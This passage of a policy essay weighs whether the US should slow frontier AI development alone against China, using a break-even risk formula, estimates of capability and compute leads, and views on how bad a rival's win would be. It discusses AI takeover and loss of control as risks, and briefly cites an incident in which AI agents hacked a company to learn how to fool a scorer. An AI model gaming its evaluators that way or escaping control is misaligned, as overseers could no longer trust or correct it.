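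The 10 percent follows from an assumption that the regime works equally well in both cases. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period and assumes the regime removes about 63 percent of that total in each case. The probability of catastrophe falls by a smaller share, 60 percent in the low case and 47 percent in the high one. The reduction is smaller in the high case because more of the danger the regime removes would have come after a catastrophe had already happened.

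Even with this larger proportional reduction, the case for slowing is much weaker in the low case. Racing scores 0.75, slowing scores 0.90 if the lead survives, and a future under a rival scores 0.35 when b is 0.3. Slowing is better only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 27 percent.

The limit on q is the highest chance of losing the lead at which slowing is still the better choice. For other views, it equals the risk that slowing removes divided by the difference between the score for slowing with the lead intact and the score for a future under the rival. In the low case, that is 0.15 divided by 0.55. The results are shown below.

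| Value of a rival's safe win | Risk falls from 75% to 40%, b = 0.3 | Risk falls from 75% to 40%, b = 0.75 | Risk falls from 25% to 10%, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.9 | Any chance | 93% | 56% |
| v = 0.5 | Any chance | 74% | 27% |
| v = 0 | 58% | 58% | 17% |
| v = −1 | 27% | 41% | 9% |

Someone who thinks the rival's victory would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe should still slow down on the AI Futures Project's numbers, unless slowing is more likely than not to lose the lead. On Gan's lower numbers, the same person should slow down only if the chance of losing the lead is no more than about one in six.

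Many AI researchers would start from an even lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which their median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, though those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed race. If slowing halves a 10 percent risk and the other inputs stay at their base values, slowing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below 8 percent. For a 5 percent risk, the limit is 4 percent. A researcher who gives the median estimate can therefore take the danger seriously and want everyone to slow down, but still oppose their own side slowing alone.

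### How other thresholds compare

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models when a state should pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the value lost by coming second, so 1 − W corresponds to v. The paper fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. It argues that the usual estimate of around 5 percent for human extinction is too low here because catastrophe also includes outcomes such as the permanent loss of human control.

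In the paper, pausing becomes a state's best response to the rival's policy once the state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. That threshold depends on the state's position. In one of four scenarios, the leader chooses to pause while the state behind it still prefers to race and close the gap. With the base-case inputs used above, a 15 percent risk is not enough to justify slowing alone unless v is above about 0.79, meaning that coming second is at most about a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. A leader who felt sure of staying in front could slow down even if it thought losing to the rival would be much worse than that.

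Some models set v at zero without much discussion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could help enforce agreements, gives defeat by a rival the same score as a catastrophe. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It adds that a more realistic score for defeat could make racing more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

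This is consistent with the first table, where a higher v makes slowing more attractive, because the alternative to racing is different there. In the first table, a state that doesn't race slows down alone and may lose, so a milder defeat makes slowing less frightening. Under an agreement, a state risks losing if it breaks the agreement and races, so a milder defeat makes breaking it less frightening. Hatred of the rival can therefore give a state reason to keep a treaty but also to refuse to slow down alone.

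With v at zero and the other inputs at their base values, the break-even risk for slowing alone is 33 percent. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials could do so without being reckless or bad at arithmetic if they regarded defeat as equal to a catastrophe and believed that slowing had a one-in-five chance of causing defeat.

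### What the formula leaves out

A side that races may still lose to the rival. Suppose the chance of losing is 10 percent if it races and 20 percent if it slows down. Slowing then adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of defeat, and the break-even risk in the base case falls from 22 to 13 percent. People who argue for racing often attribute the whole danger of a rival's victory to slowing, although part of that danger exists at any speed.

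The rival may also be weighing these risks and react to the slowdown, which a fixed value of q can't represent. If it slows down too, q falls, but if it sees an opening and speeds up, both q and b may rise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and find that one can sometimes gain by pausing on its own, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster.

A rival can cause a catastrophe even while it is behind. Suppose the chance of that is 10 percent. If the danger is the same whether the leader races or slows, finishing first is worth a little less and the break-even risk drops to 20 percent. But if finishing first brings a decisive advantage, a leader who finished quickly might be able to stop the rival's project before it went wrong. If a fast finish removed the danger completely and a slow one left it in place, the break-even risk would rise to 33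 percent.

Delay has other downsides that the formula omits. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics continue while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them. At some point, further delay would increase these other risks more than it reduced the risk from AI. Alexander thinks that point is decades away, so it matters little for a slowdown of a year or two. If a slowdown did reduce the value of a safe win by 3 percent, for instance through deaths that better medicine would have prevented, the break-even risk would rise from 22 to 27 percent.

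The inputs are also judgments, as Gan acknowledges about the 75 and 40 percent figures. Because each policy's score changes linearly with p, someone who is uncertain only about p can use its average value. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 45 percent can use 25 percent.

The same shortcut fails for r. For example, alignment might be either easy, with a 5 percent risk, or hard, with a 45 percent risk, and the two might be equally likely. If slowing removes half the risk in both cases, it removes 12.5 percentage points on average, which is enough to beat racing in the base case. If it instead removes nine tenths of the risk when alignment is easy but only a tenth when it is hard, the average of r is still one half, but slowing removes only 4.5 points and racing is better. If those two fractions are swapped, so that delay helps most when alignment is hard,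 slowing removes 20.5 points and is better than racing. Two people can therefore agree on every average in the formula and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks extra time helps mainly with problems that developers would have solved anyway.

### Should an irreversible outcome go into an average?

An expected value averages the score for a catastrophe with the scores for the other outcomes. Many people find this strange when the catastrophe is permanent. The race happens only once, so there are no repeated attempts to average over, and no later success can make up for human extinction.

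Expected value can apply to a choice made only once. Its defenders argue that anyone who chooses consistently between gambles, even one-time gambles, is acting as if they maximized the average of some score. That score must reflect everything they care about, including the loss of all future chances to recover. A person who thinks the base case gives extinction too little weight may simply disagree with the value of v, which compares the harm of losing to the rival with the harm of a catastrophe.

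Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the base case implies, while a rival's victory is no worse than before. This raises v, the value of a rival's victory on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.5 to 0.95, and the break-even risk falls from 22 to 11 percent. Making the catastrophe a thousand times as bad barely lowers the break-even risk further, because it approaches a limit of 10 percent, the figure for someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe.

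The limit is above zero because slowing has a 20 percent chance of putting the rival in front, and the rival then has a 30 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, which leaves a 6 percent risk that greater caution at home cannot remove. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe were 75 percent, the limit would rise to 25 percent. Because slowing and racing both risk an irreversible disaster, a rule against ever risking one cannot decide between them. Comparing their worst outcomes does not help either, at least for those who think a rival's victory would be less bad than a catastrophe, because the worst outcome of both policies is then a catastrophe.

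A more convincing argument for slowing based on irreversibility is that a side that slows down can usually speed up again, but nobody can reverse a takeover. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it recommends that the US slow down even without China. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the US could accelerate, and the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development halted. The formula treats slowing as a one-time decision, so it overstates the danger of slowing for a side that watches its rival and can change course. If the ability to speed up again halved q to 10 percent, the break-even risk in the base case would fall to 12 percent.

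Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. When an investment is irreversible and its outcome uncertain, a small expected profit often doesn't justify investing today, because waiting may reveal that the project is a bad one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies the idea to AGI, where waiting also raises the chance that the system will be safe but gives someone else time to finish first. The option is worth most when the leader would get a clear warning that the rival was catching up. If AI began to improve itself so fast that a rival could overtake the leader within weeks, the warning might come too late, and losing the lead could itself be irreversible.

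Even if the comparison is correct, the better of the two policies may still be unacceptable. At the break-even point in the base case, slowing down still leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project uses that standard to show how lax its own proposal is, since the proposal's 40 percent figure is roughly 1 percent per month for each of three companies. It also points out that regulators would have to judge the danger in advance, because they could not learn from the first failure. A regulator who applied anything close to the aviation standard would reject both racing and slowing alone, and would want the rival to slow down as well.

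## How bad would it be if a rival got there first?

The break-even formula uses one number, v, for the value of a safe win by the rival. Ruth put it at 0.9 and Karl at 0.1. The number is an average over very different outcomes, because a rival who builds advanced AI first and keeps control of it might gain only a commercial and military edge, or might end up ruling the world. To estimate v, we have to judge how likely a lead is to become domination and how bad domination would be.

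Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: being overtaken, war, and losing control of the AI. Only the first belongs in v, because the formula already counts a rival's loss of control under b, and war could break out before anybody wins. They see reasons to doubt that a state would attack another's AI programme: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, the attack might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count missiles, so both sides might also enter a war expecting to win it. These dangers exist whichever side is ahead, so they shouldn't be counted only in the future where the rival leads.

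### Military domination

Amodei gives AI-driven drones as an example of how China could dominate democracies. Bauschard objects that a better model is not enough to produce a drone, because somebody must also design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the weapons to the fighting. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark and can defeat countermeasures. In his view, an advantage would matter if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could not detect, counter or recover from the attacks.

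Cyberattack is the quickest route because it needs no factories. Anthropic thinks a state could start using a new ability to find software flaws for military purposes within weeks. It warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. But an American company built that model first, when Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead, and the US did not gain the power to dictate to China. The model also helped defenders. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

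Anyone who expects a few months' lead to be decisive must think that such a lead will matter far more in the future than it has in the past. Aschenbrenner does, because he thinks AI may improve itself very quickly. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that a system far beyond human ability might shut down the other side's forces by hacking, or threaten their leaders with drone swarms, before the system's owner had built much new hardware.

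Scott Alexander describes this scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he imagines going to bed with China six months ahead and waking to find that it has fusion power and starships. He was sceptical that AI would improve so fast, but he wrote when Joe Biden was president and AI did much less of the research on its successors. His other point holds up better today. The people he knows who expect such a jump also expect the AI to escape control, because nobody would have time to correct the system between one level of ability and the next. So the faster a lead turns into domination, the less likely the rival's win is to be safe. Someone who sets v very low because they expect AI to improve overnight should usually set b high.

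A leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage the other side's nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. LawAI, a legal research institute, says a country that did this would be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory, but is not sure that AI could give a country this advantage.

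In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI cannot give anyone total dominance over a state with a secure second strike (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). An attacker would have to disable almost every weapon at once, using methods nobody has tried in war, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities. Rendall and colleagues say AI might even make some nuclear forces easier to protect.

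*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the opposite view, that nuclear weapons would protect a state only for a time. A state without comparable AI could not improve its deterrent fast enough and would eventually lose it. That may be true of a state that stays behind, but a state that is only months behind can use the time to develop its own AI or steal the leader's, so its arsenal only has to survive until it catches up. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could steal an American model and then overtake its makers by being less careful. If China were ahead, it would have to worry about American spies too, though a secretive state might guard its models better.

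The rival must also want to dominate. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery considers the claim that China's ambitions have been limited only because it lacked the means, such as a stronger navy. That claim has to rest on a general view of human nature and government. The opposing argument is that a monopoly on superintelligence would make conquest easy and almost certain to succeed, so China would obviously attempt it. If governments behave that way, there is reason to fear an American monopoly too. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the CCP intends.

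### Coercion short of war

A rival that could not conquer other countries might still coerce them through threats and economic weight. Aschenbrenner thinks automated industry could grow by tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would be far larger than the others. This assumes that the others' growth rates don't catch up. If two equal economies are growing by 3 percent a year and one jumps to 30 percent two years before the other does, the later one ends up about 63 percent as large and stays at that ratio.

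Even a huge economic advantage gives a country less control over a rival than one might expect. In an interview with Rodriguez, Lalwani and Winter-Levy said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the US has limited leverage on issues Russia cares deeply about because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. If two economies started equal and the AI leader's grew by 30 percent a year while its rival's grew by 3 percent, the leader's would take almost 12 years to become 15 times larger.

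One reader of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thinks that industrial capacity is the most likely source of a large military advantage, and that China has a reasonable chance of gaining such an advantage through automation. The reader expects it to be less decisive and less permanent than the advantage people imagine superintelligence would bring. It would also depend less on who has the best model, so racing to build it would do less to prevent a Chinese advantage.

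Nuclear deterrence protects only some countries, and only on matters important enough to make the threat believable. A country without nuclear weapons, or one that doubts whether its ally would fight for it, would have much less to bargain with. Some kinds of pressure may also be hard to deter. For example, a government can hardly threaten nuclear war over a propaganda campaign it cannot trace. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI but warns that AGI could still undermine social cohesion and put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands.

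### Worldwide surveillance

Surveillance requires the smallest lead, and perhaps none. According to Anthropic, Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage. Chinese exports of the technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Aschenbrenner expects later systems to check every citizen for disloyalty, using lie detection that is almost never wrong.

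A government could probably do much of this with models a year or two behind the best. If so, people in China would live under such surveillance whether their country came first or second, and only the extra surveillance that a Chinese lead made possible should lower v. It is doubtful that the surveillance would extend to the whole world, because the rival would need access to other countries' phones, networks and police, and foreign governments would have to grant it or be too weak to refuse. Some autocrats would gladly buy the system. In democracies, the risk depends mostly on the rival having already won by force or threats.

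### Permanent authoritarian rule

Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers mutinied, crowds rebelled, foreign armies invaded, or the dictator died and the successors changed course. Obedient robotic police and soldiers could remove the danger of coups and revolts, and world domination would leave no foreign armies to invade.

A dictatorship could still end because its rulers die or change their minds. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew the objection that the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in a century. Its author replied that people in power could use superintelligence to lock in their values. To lock them in permanently, a ruler would have to leave instructions that no successor could change, and the machines would have to follow them faithfully for thousands of years. Rendall and colleagues warn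 that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay aligned. If alignment failed after a century, the dictatorship would end in the misalignment catastrophe that its founders had avoided.

There are few numerical estimates of this danger. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gives a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. In a post on Econlib (2008), he adds that people who turn to world government to manage global risks could easily be preparing the way for a totalitarian one. His estimate predates modern AI and does not assume that a dictatorship already controls superintelligence. With that assumption, the probability should be considerably higher.

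### What Karl has to believe

Each of these steps depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a safe win gives the rival a decisive advantage in 40 percent of cases, and the rival uses it to rule everyone else in half of those. Then 20 percent of safe wins lead to domination. If domination scores 0, the same as a catastrophe, and the other 80 percent of safe wins score 0.9 because the rival has only an ordinary edge, v is 0.72.

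To reach his figure of 0.1 with the same two scores, Karl would have to think that domination follows 89 percent of the rival's safe wins. Or he could accept the 20 percent and score domination at −3.1, which would put it about three times as far below a catastrophe as a safe win by his own side is above it. Either view is possible, but both are much stronger than the belief that a Chinese victory would be terrible. People who argue from the horror of permanent tyranny to a very low v often don't multiply how bad it would be by how likely it is.

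### Is domination as bad as a catastrophe?

Some people think a rival getting there first could be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential risk because it would deprive all later generations of a good future. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed a similar preference, though communist rule was much less permanent.

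Alexander is close to the other extreme. If a superintelligence obeyed its owner and produced enormous abundance, he would hardly mind whether the owner was Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg. He thinks Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power. The ruler would only need enough decency not to spoil the result, and Alexander believes all three men have it. He thinks the difference between them should count for little against the chance of survival. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he grants that the more important AI becomes, the more it matters that the free world gets it first.

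Alexander's argument about the camps explains why a secure ruler might not need to be cruel, but that isn't a reason to expect kindness. The forum essay also suggests that an unassailable CCP might tolerate more dissent, but it acknowledges that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control. Its author still expects the average person in a CCP-led future to live fairly well, and worries mainly that such a future would miss most of the value it could have had. Recent centuries have brought greater concern for peasants, women, minorities and animals, and the author thinks free societies are more likely to continue that progress. When a reader asked for a citation for the essay's claim that research in moral philosophy is far stronger in the West than in China, the author conceded that it was more of an impression.

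A human ruler could also be worse than a misaligned AI. Tom Davidson leans towards that view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Developers reward AI systems for kindness and honesty, while evolution often favoured selfishness in people. Someone who seizes the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and people can be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI with strange goals probably would not be. Davidson recognises that an AI takeover would mean alignment had at least partly failed. He also notes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward success more than kindness. The July attack, in which agents hacked a company to learn how to fool a scorer, is some evidence for this second worry.

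LessWrong replies to the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* concentrate on extinction. One reader argues that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, since most of what people want, even the wish to be feared, involves other people. An AI with unpredictable goals doesn't need people in this way. Life under a tyrant might also improve one day, but extinction is final. Another reader answers that a Hitler with no practical constraints might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity and replaced them with AI companions he liked better.

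Davidson's argument applies more to one person or a small group who takes over than to a state whose leaders already hold office. A party leader has usually survived a ruthless competition too, but other officials may limit what he can do, at least at first. The possibility of a sadistic ruler lowers v, because a small chance of deliberate torture on a vast scale could outweigh many tolerable outcomes. A survey reported in the comments on the forum essay found that about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme punishment that lasts forever, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. These figures are weak evidence of what either country's leaders would do, but they are high enough in both countries to be worrying whoever wins.

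### Whose interests count?

People who agree on all these facts can still choose different values. A nationalist may count only the citizens of the losing country, who would lose their independence and perhaps their freedom. Others may count everyone now alive, or everyone who will ever live. The invented scores below are for domination itself, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for a safe win by one's own side. They are based on the assumption that people in the losing country would live 40 percent as well under the rival's rule, and people in the world as a whole 70 percent as well. The other assumptions are that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that permanent rule would achieve a tenth of what that future could have been worth.

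| Whose interests count | Rule lasts 50 years | Rule lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| People now living in the losing country | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Everyone now alive | About 0.7 | About 0.7 |
| Everyone who will ever live | Above 0.99 | 0.1 |

Whether domination is permanent makes little difference to people now alive, because 50 years covers most of the time they have left. It makes almost all the difference to someone who counts all future people, because 50 years of tyranny would be a tiny part of a million-year future, while extinction would lose all of it. On these numbers, that person gives domination a lower rating than someone who counts only the living does if the chance of it becoming permanent is above one in three.

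The figure of a tenth reflects the forum essay's worry about lost moral progress. Someone who doubts that worry, and thinks a permanent empire of fairly happy people would be 70 percent as good as the alternative, would use 0.7 there too. Concern for future generations therefore supports a race only for someone who also believes the rival's rule would be permanent and much worse than the alternative.

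Nearly four in five people live outside the US and China, and many of them have less reason to prefer one winner. A contributor to *About the US vs. China argument* suggests that outsiders should compare how the two states behave abroad rather than how they govern at home. The contributor argues that someone far from both countries is more likely to be bombed by the US than by China. Past behaviour may not predict how a state will act once it has gained overwhelming power. But v may be close to 1 for these outsiders, and a catastrophe would kill them as surely as it would kill Americans.

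### Could one's own side abuse the same power?

Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the US. Robotic soldiers would remove the need for human consent in Washington as well as Beijing. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats a group of people seizing power through AI as one way the rest of humanity could be disempowered, and that group could come from any country.

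The usual reply is that institutions differ. Contributors to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* mention American courts, newspapers, elections and non-profit organisations, which might expose reckless decisions or stop someone from using an early AGI to concentrate power. Voters could also change course every few years while AI was transforming the economy. One contributor expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally, but another notes that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism". The forum essay adds that a state may stop looking after people whose work it no longer needs unless they still have political power, which would make elections more important after AGI than before it.

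These are good reasons to think abuse is less likely in a democracy, provided its institutions survive. Those institutions were designed for a government that needed human officials, and a leader with obedient machines could ignore a court. The forum essay's author thinks the risk of American backsliding is very real but prefers it to having a country that is already autocratic build advanced AI first. A government project would also change the odds of abuse by putting the strongest systems under one command.

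The formula gives a safe win by one's own side a score of 1, which assumes that the win does not lead to a dictatorship at home. If there is a 20 percent chance that it does, and that outcome is worth 0.3, the win is worth 0.86 on average. A rival's win worth 0.5 is then 58 percent as good as one's own, so v rises from 0.5 to 0.58, which still leaves the rival's win worse.

Few real decisions determine whether the US or China gets superintelligence. A contributor to the same discussion thinks the choice is more often between the US reaching AGI 6 to 12 months before China and reaching it 3 to 6 months before. A slower pace would then put those extra months at risk, and they may matter much less than the difference between freedom and permanent tyranny.

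## How large is the lead, and how much of it would slowing cost?

In the break-even formula, q is the chance that slowing down causes the rival to build advanced AI first. The base case used 20 percent, without any evidence for that figure. For the US and China, a better estimate depends on two leads. The lead in model capability is the time China would need to match today's best American models, which is a matter of months. The lead in compute is how much more computing power the US has, and China would probably need years to close it.

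### Measuring the two leads

Most recent estimates put the capability lead at four to nine months. The AI Futures Project estimated four to eight months in August. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave six to nine in November, the same range David Sacks used in June. Parekh thinks new American restrictions have stretched the lead to about nine months, from three to six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit.

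Some estimates of the U.S. lead are much lower. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford study which found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI claimed in July that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best models available from American firms.

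Analysts usually measure this gap by how long after an American model a Chinese model first reaches a given score on a set of tests. The result depends on which tests they use, and developers can train their models to do well on the famous ones. This method also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. The AI Futures Project does not give a method for its range. A difference of two or three months between estimates therefore means little.

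Compute is easier to count, because analysts can add up chips and convert them to a common unit. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77 percent of a compute total and China 12 percent, or a little over six to one. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Forethought, a research institute, puts it at nine. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, starts from a ratio of six. The estimates may differ partly because of what each count includes, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

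In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

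Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites does not give the national ratio, because a country can spread its chips over many places. But only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China does not seem to have a site that rivals Colossus 2.

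China can't quickly close the compute gap by making more chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis with a similar figure for 2026, 4 percent, and a forecast of 2 percent for 2027. One obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

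### Why Forethought thinks pacing is affordable

The best argument that the US could slow down without harming its national security rests on compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether it would harm American national security. To pace development, the government might, for example, cap the compute that companies use for research while letting them keep selling their existing models.

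Parrack first argues that a steadier pace might lose no time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that loses two months a year to such setbacks makes ten months of progress, which it could match by running at 83 percent of full speed without them. Avoiding setbacks could therefore make up for a mild slowdown, but hardly for one that halves the speed of research.

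A company with more chips can do research faster because it can run more automated researchers and more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which is much less than the ninefold gap between the two countries as a whole.

The extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and a second team may only repeat what the first has found. Parrack therefore thinks that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. This is close to the square root of 3.5, as it would be if quadrupling compute doubled research speed. If quadrupling compute made research only 1.5 times as fast, 3.5 times the compute would make it about 1.4 times as fast.

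An American laboratory could give up this advantage without falling behind. It could match the compute its Chinese counterpart uses for research with 29 percent of what it would use if it devoted the same share to research, and put the rest into safety, security and serving paying customers. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory and still slowly extend its lead.

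The ratio of American to Chinese compute spending depends heavily on which companies one compares. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. An American laboratory has far more room to slow down against small rivals like these than against larger ones.

Finally, Parrack argues that even if China caught up and both countries had equally good models, the US could still run about nine times as many copies, in offices and laboratories and, if needed, in the armed forces. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker. This would make parity much less dangerous, but it would help less if China had the better model, because many weaker systems may not be able to do what one stronger system can.

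### Three ways this could fail

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If China put half of its compute into research, the US could match that amount with less than 6 percent of its national total, and would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for other uses. Parrack thinks each leading American laboratory could also match China's research compute on its own, with a small fraction of the laboratory's total.

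That last claim is doubtful. If the Chinese company in Parrack's comparison has a fifth of its country's compute, an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much has only 70 percent of China's total. Matching half of China's compute would then take about 71 percent of the laboratory's own. The United States has more compute than China, but a single American laboratory can't necessarily use all of it, and a Chinese project that pooled the country's compute would have more than any one of those laboratories.

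A failure of export controls would do more damage, because the compute advantage depends on them. The US already licenses exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Rhodium Group compares two possible policies:

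| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles | Ratio in 2030 if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent American compute through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict limits on rental, smuggling and H200 exports | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium expects something in between. Even under the looser policy, the US keeps a large advantage through 2027, so failing export controls would be a much bigger problem for a slowdown of several years than for one lasting a year. They would also hurt a country that was racing, because faster research doesn't stop chips from crossing borders.

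Parrack's remaining worry is that the US might lose its lead by accident. It could limit its research compute to twice China's but underestimate how much China has. The top of the Horinger estimate's range is almost four times the bottom, so this could easily happen. If China had twice the research compute that Washington thought, the limit would leave the US with no advantage. The US could lift the limit once it noticed, because it would still have the chips, which would be serving customers, but it would have to make up the months it took to notice and to train a better model.

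Today's lead also seems too small to fit this estimate. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones and nothing leaked, the capability lead would grow by nearly six months every year, going from zero to nine months in about a year and a half. Export controls have held back China's compute for longer than that. Parrack can fairly answer that companies have only recently begun using compute to run automated researchers, and that a follower can imitate what the leader has to discover. Imitation probably explains much of the shortfall.

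### How a lead leaks

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to erase a lead, because the thief skips all the research and training. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and that companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. China would still need chips to run a stolen model, so it would have an equally good model but could run far fewer copies.

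Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is slower than stealing the model but needs no break-in. It can bring a follower close to the leader but not easily past it, because the answers can teach only what the leader's model already does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) give distillation particular attention in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and is comparatively easy to fix. A company can block suspicious accounts, or keep its best model to itself and give up the revenue.

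Chinese companies also get American chips through smugglers and data centres abroad. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on whether AI safety would make America lose, Scott Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. In November the US government restricted the renting of American chips in overseas data centres and required licences for exports to five countries where smuggling is common. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

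Other knowledge reaches China openly, through published research and through researchers who return with what they learned in American laboratories. Chinese developers can also buy training environments, the simulated tasks on which AI agents practise. Export controls don't cover ideas in public papers, and stopping publication would slow American researchers too.

### What a year of slowing would cost

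tilmanr and Schaeffer conclude that the size of the present gap is the wrong thing to ask about. What matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down, and that depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies would have no new American models and algorithms to learn from. Taking the middle of that range, China would need twelve months to make six months of progress. These figures suggest that roughly half of China's current speed comes from copying American work.

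The next table starts from a six-month lead and shows how much of it would remain a year later, measured in months of progress at today's pace. It assumes that if American progress slows, the progress China makes by copying slows in proportion.

| American pace | Half of China's progress is copied | China keeps up without copying | Copying stops and China slows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 | 6 | 12 |
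| Three-quarter speed | 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Half speed | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Complete halt | 0 | Lost after six months | 0 |

Copying weakens the case for racing because China gains part of every American advance. If half of China's progress comes from copying, six months of extra American work adds only three months to the lead. Racing may shorten the lead if companies build a very capable model before they can protect it. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing research while rapidly improving security might leave the US further ahead by the time AI surpasses people.

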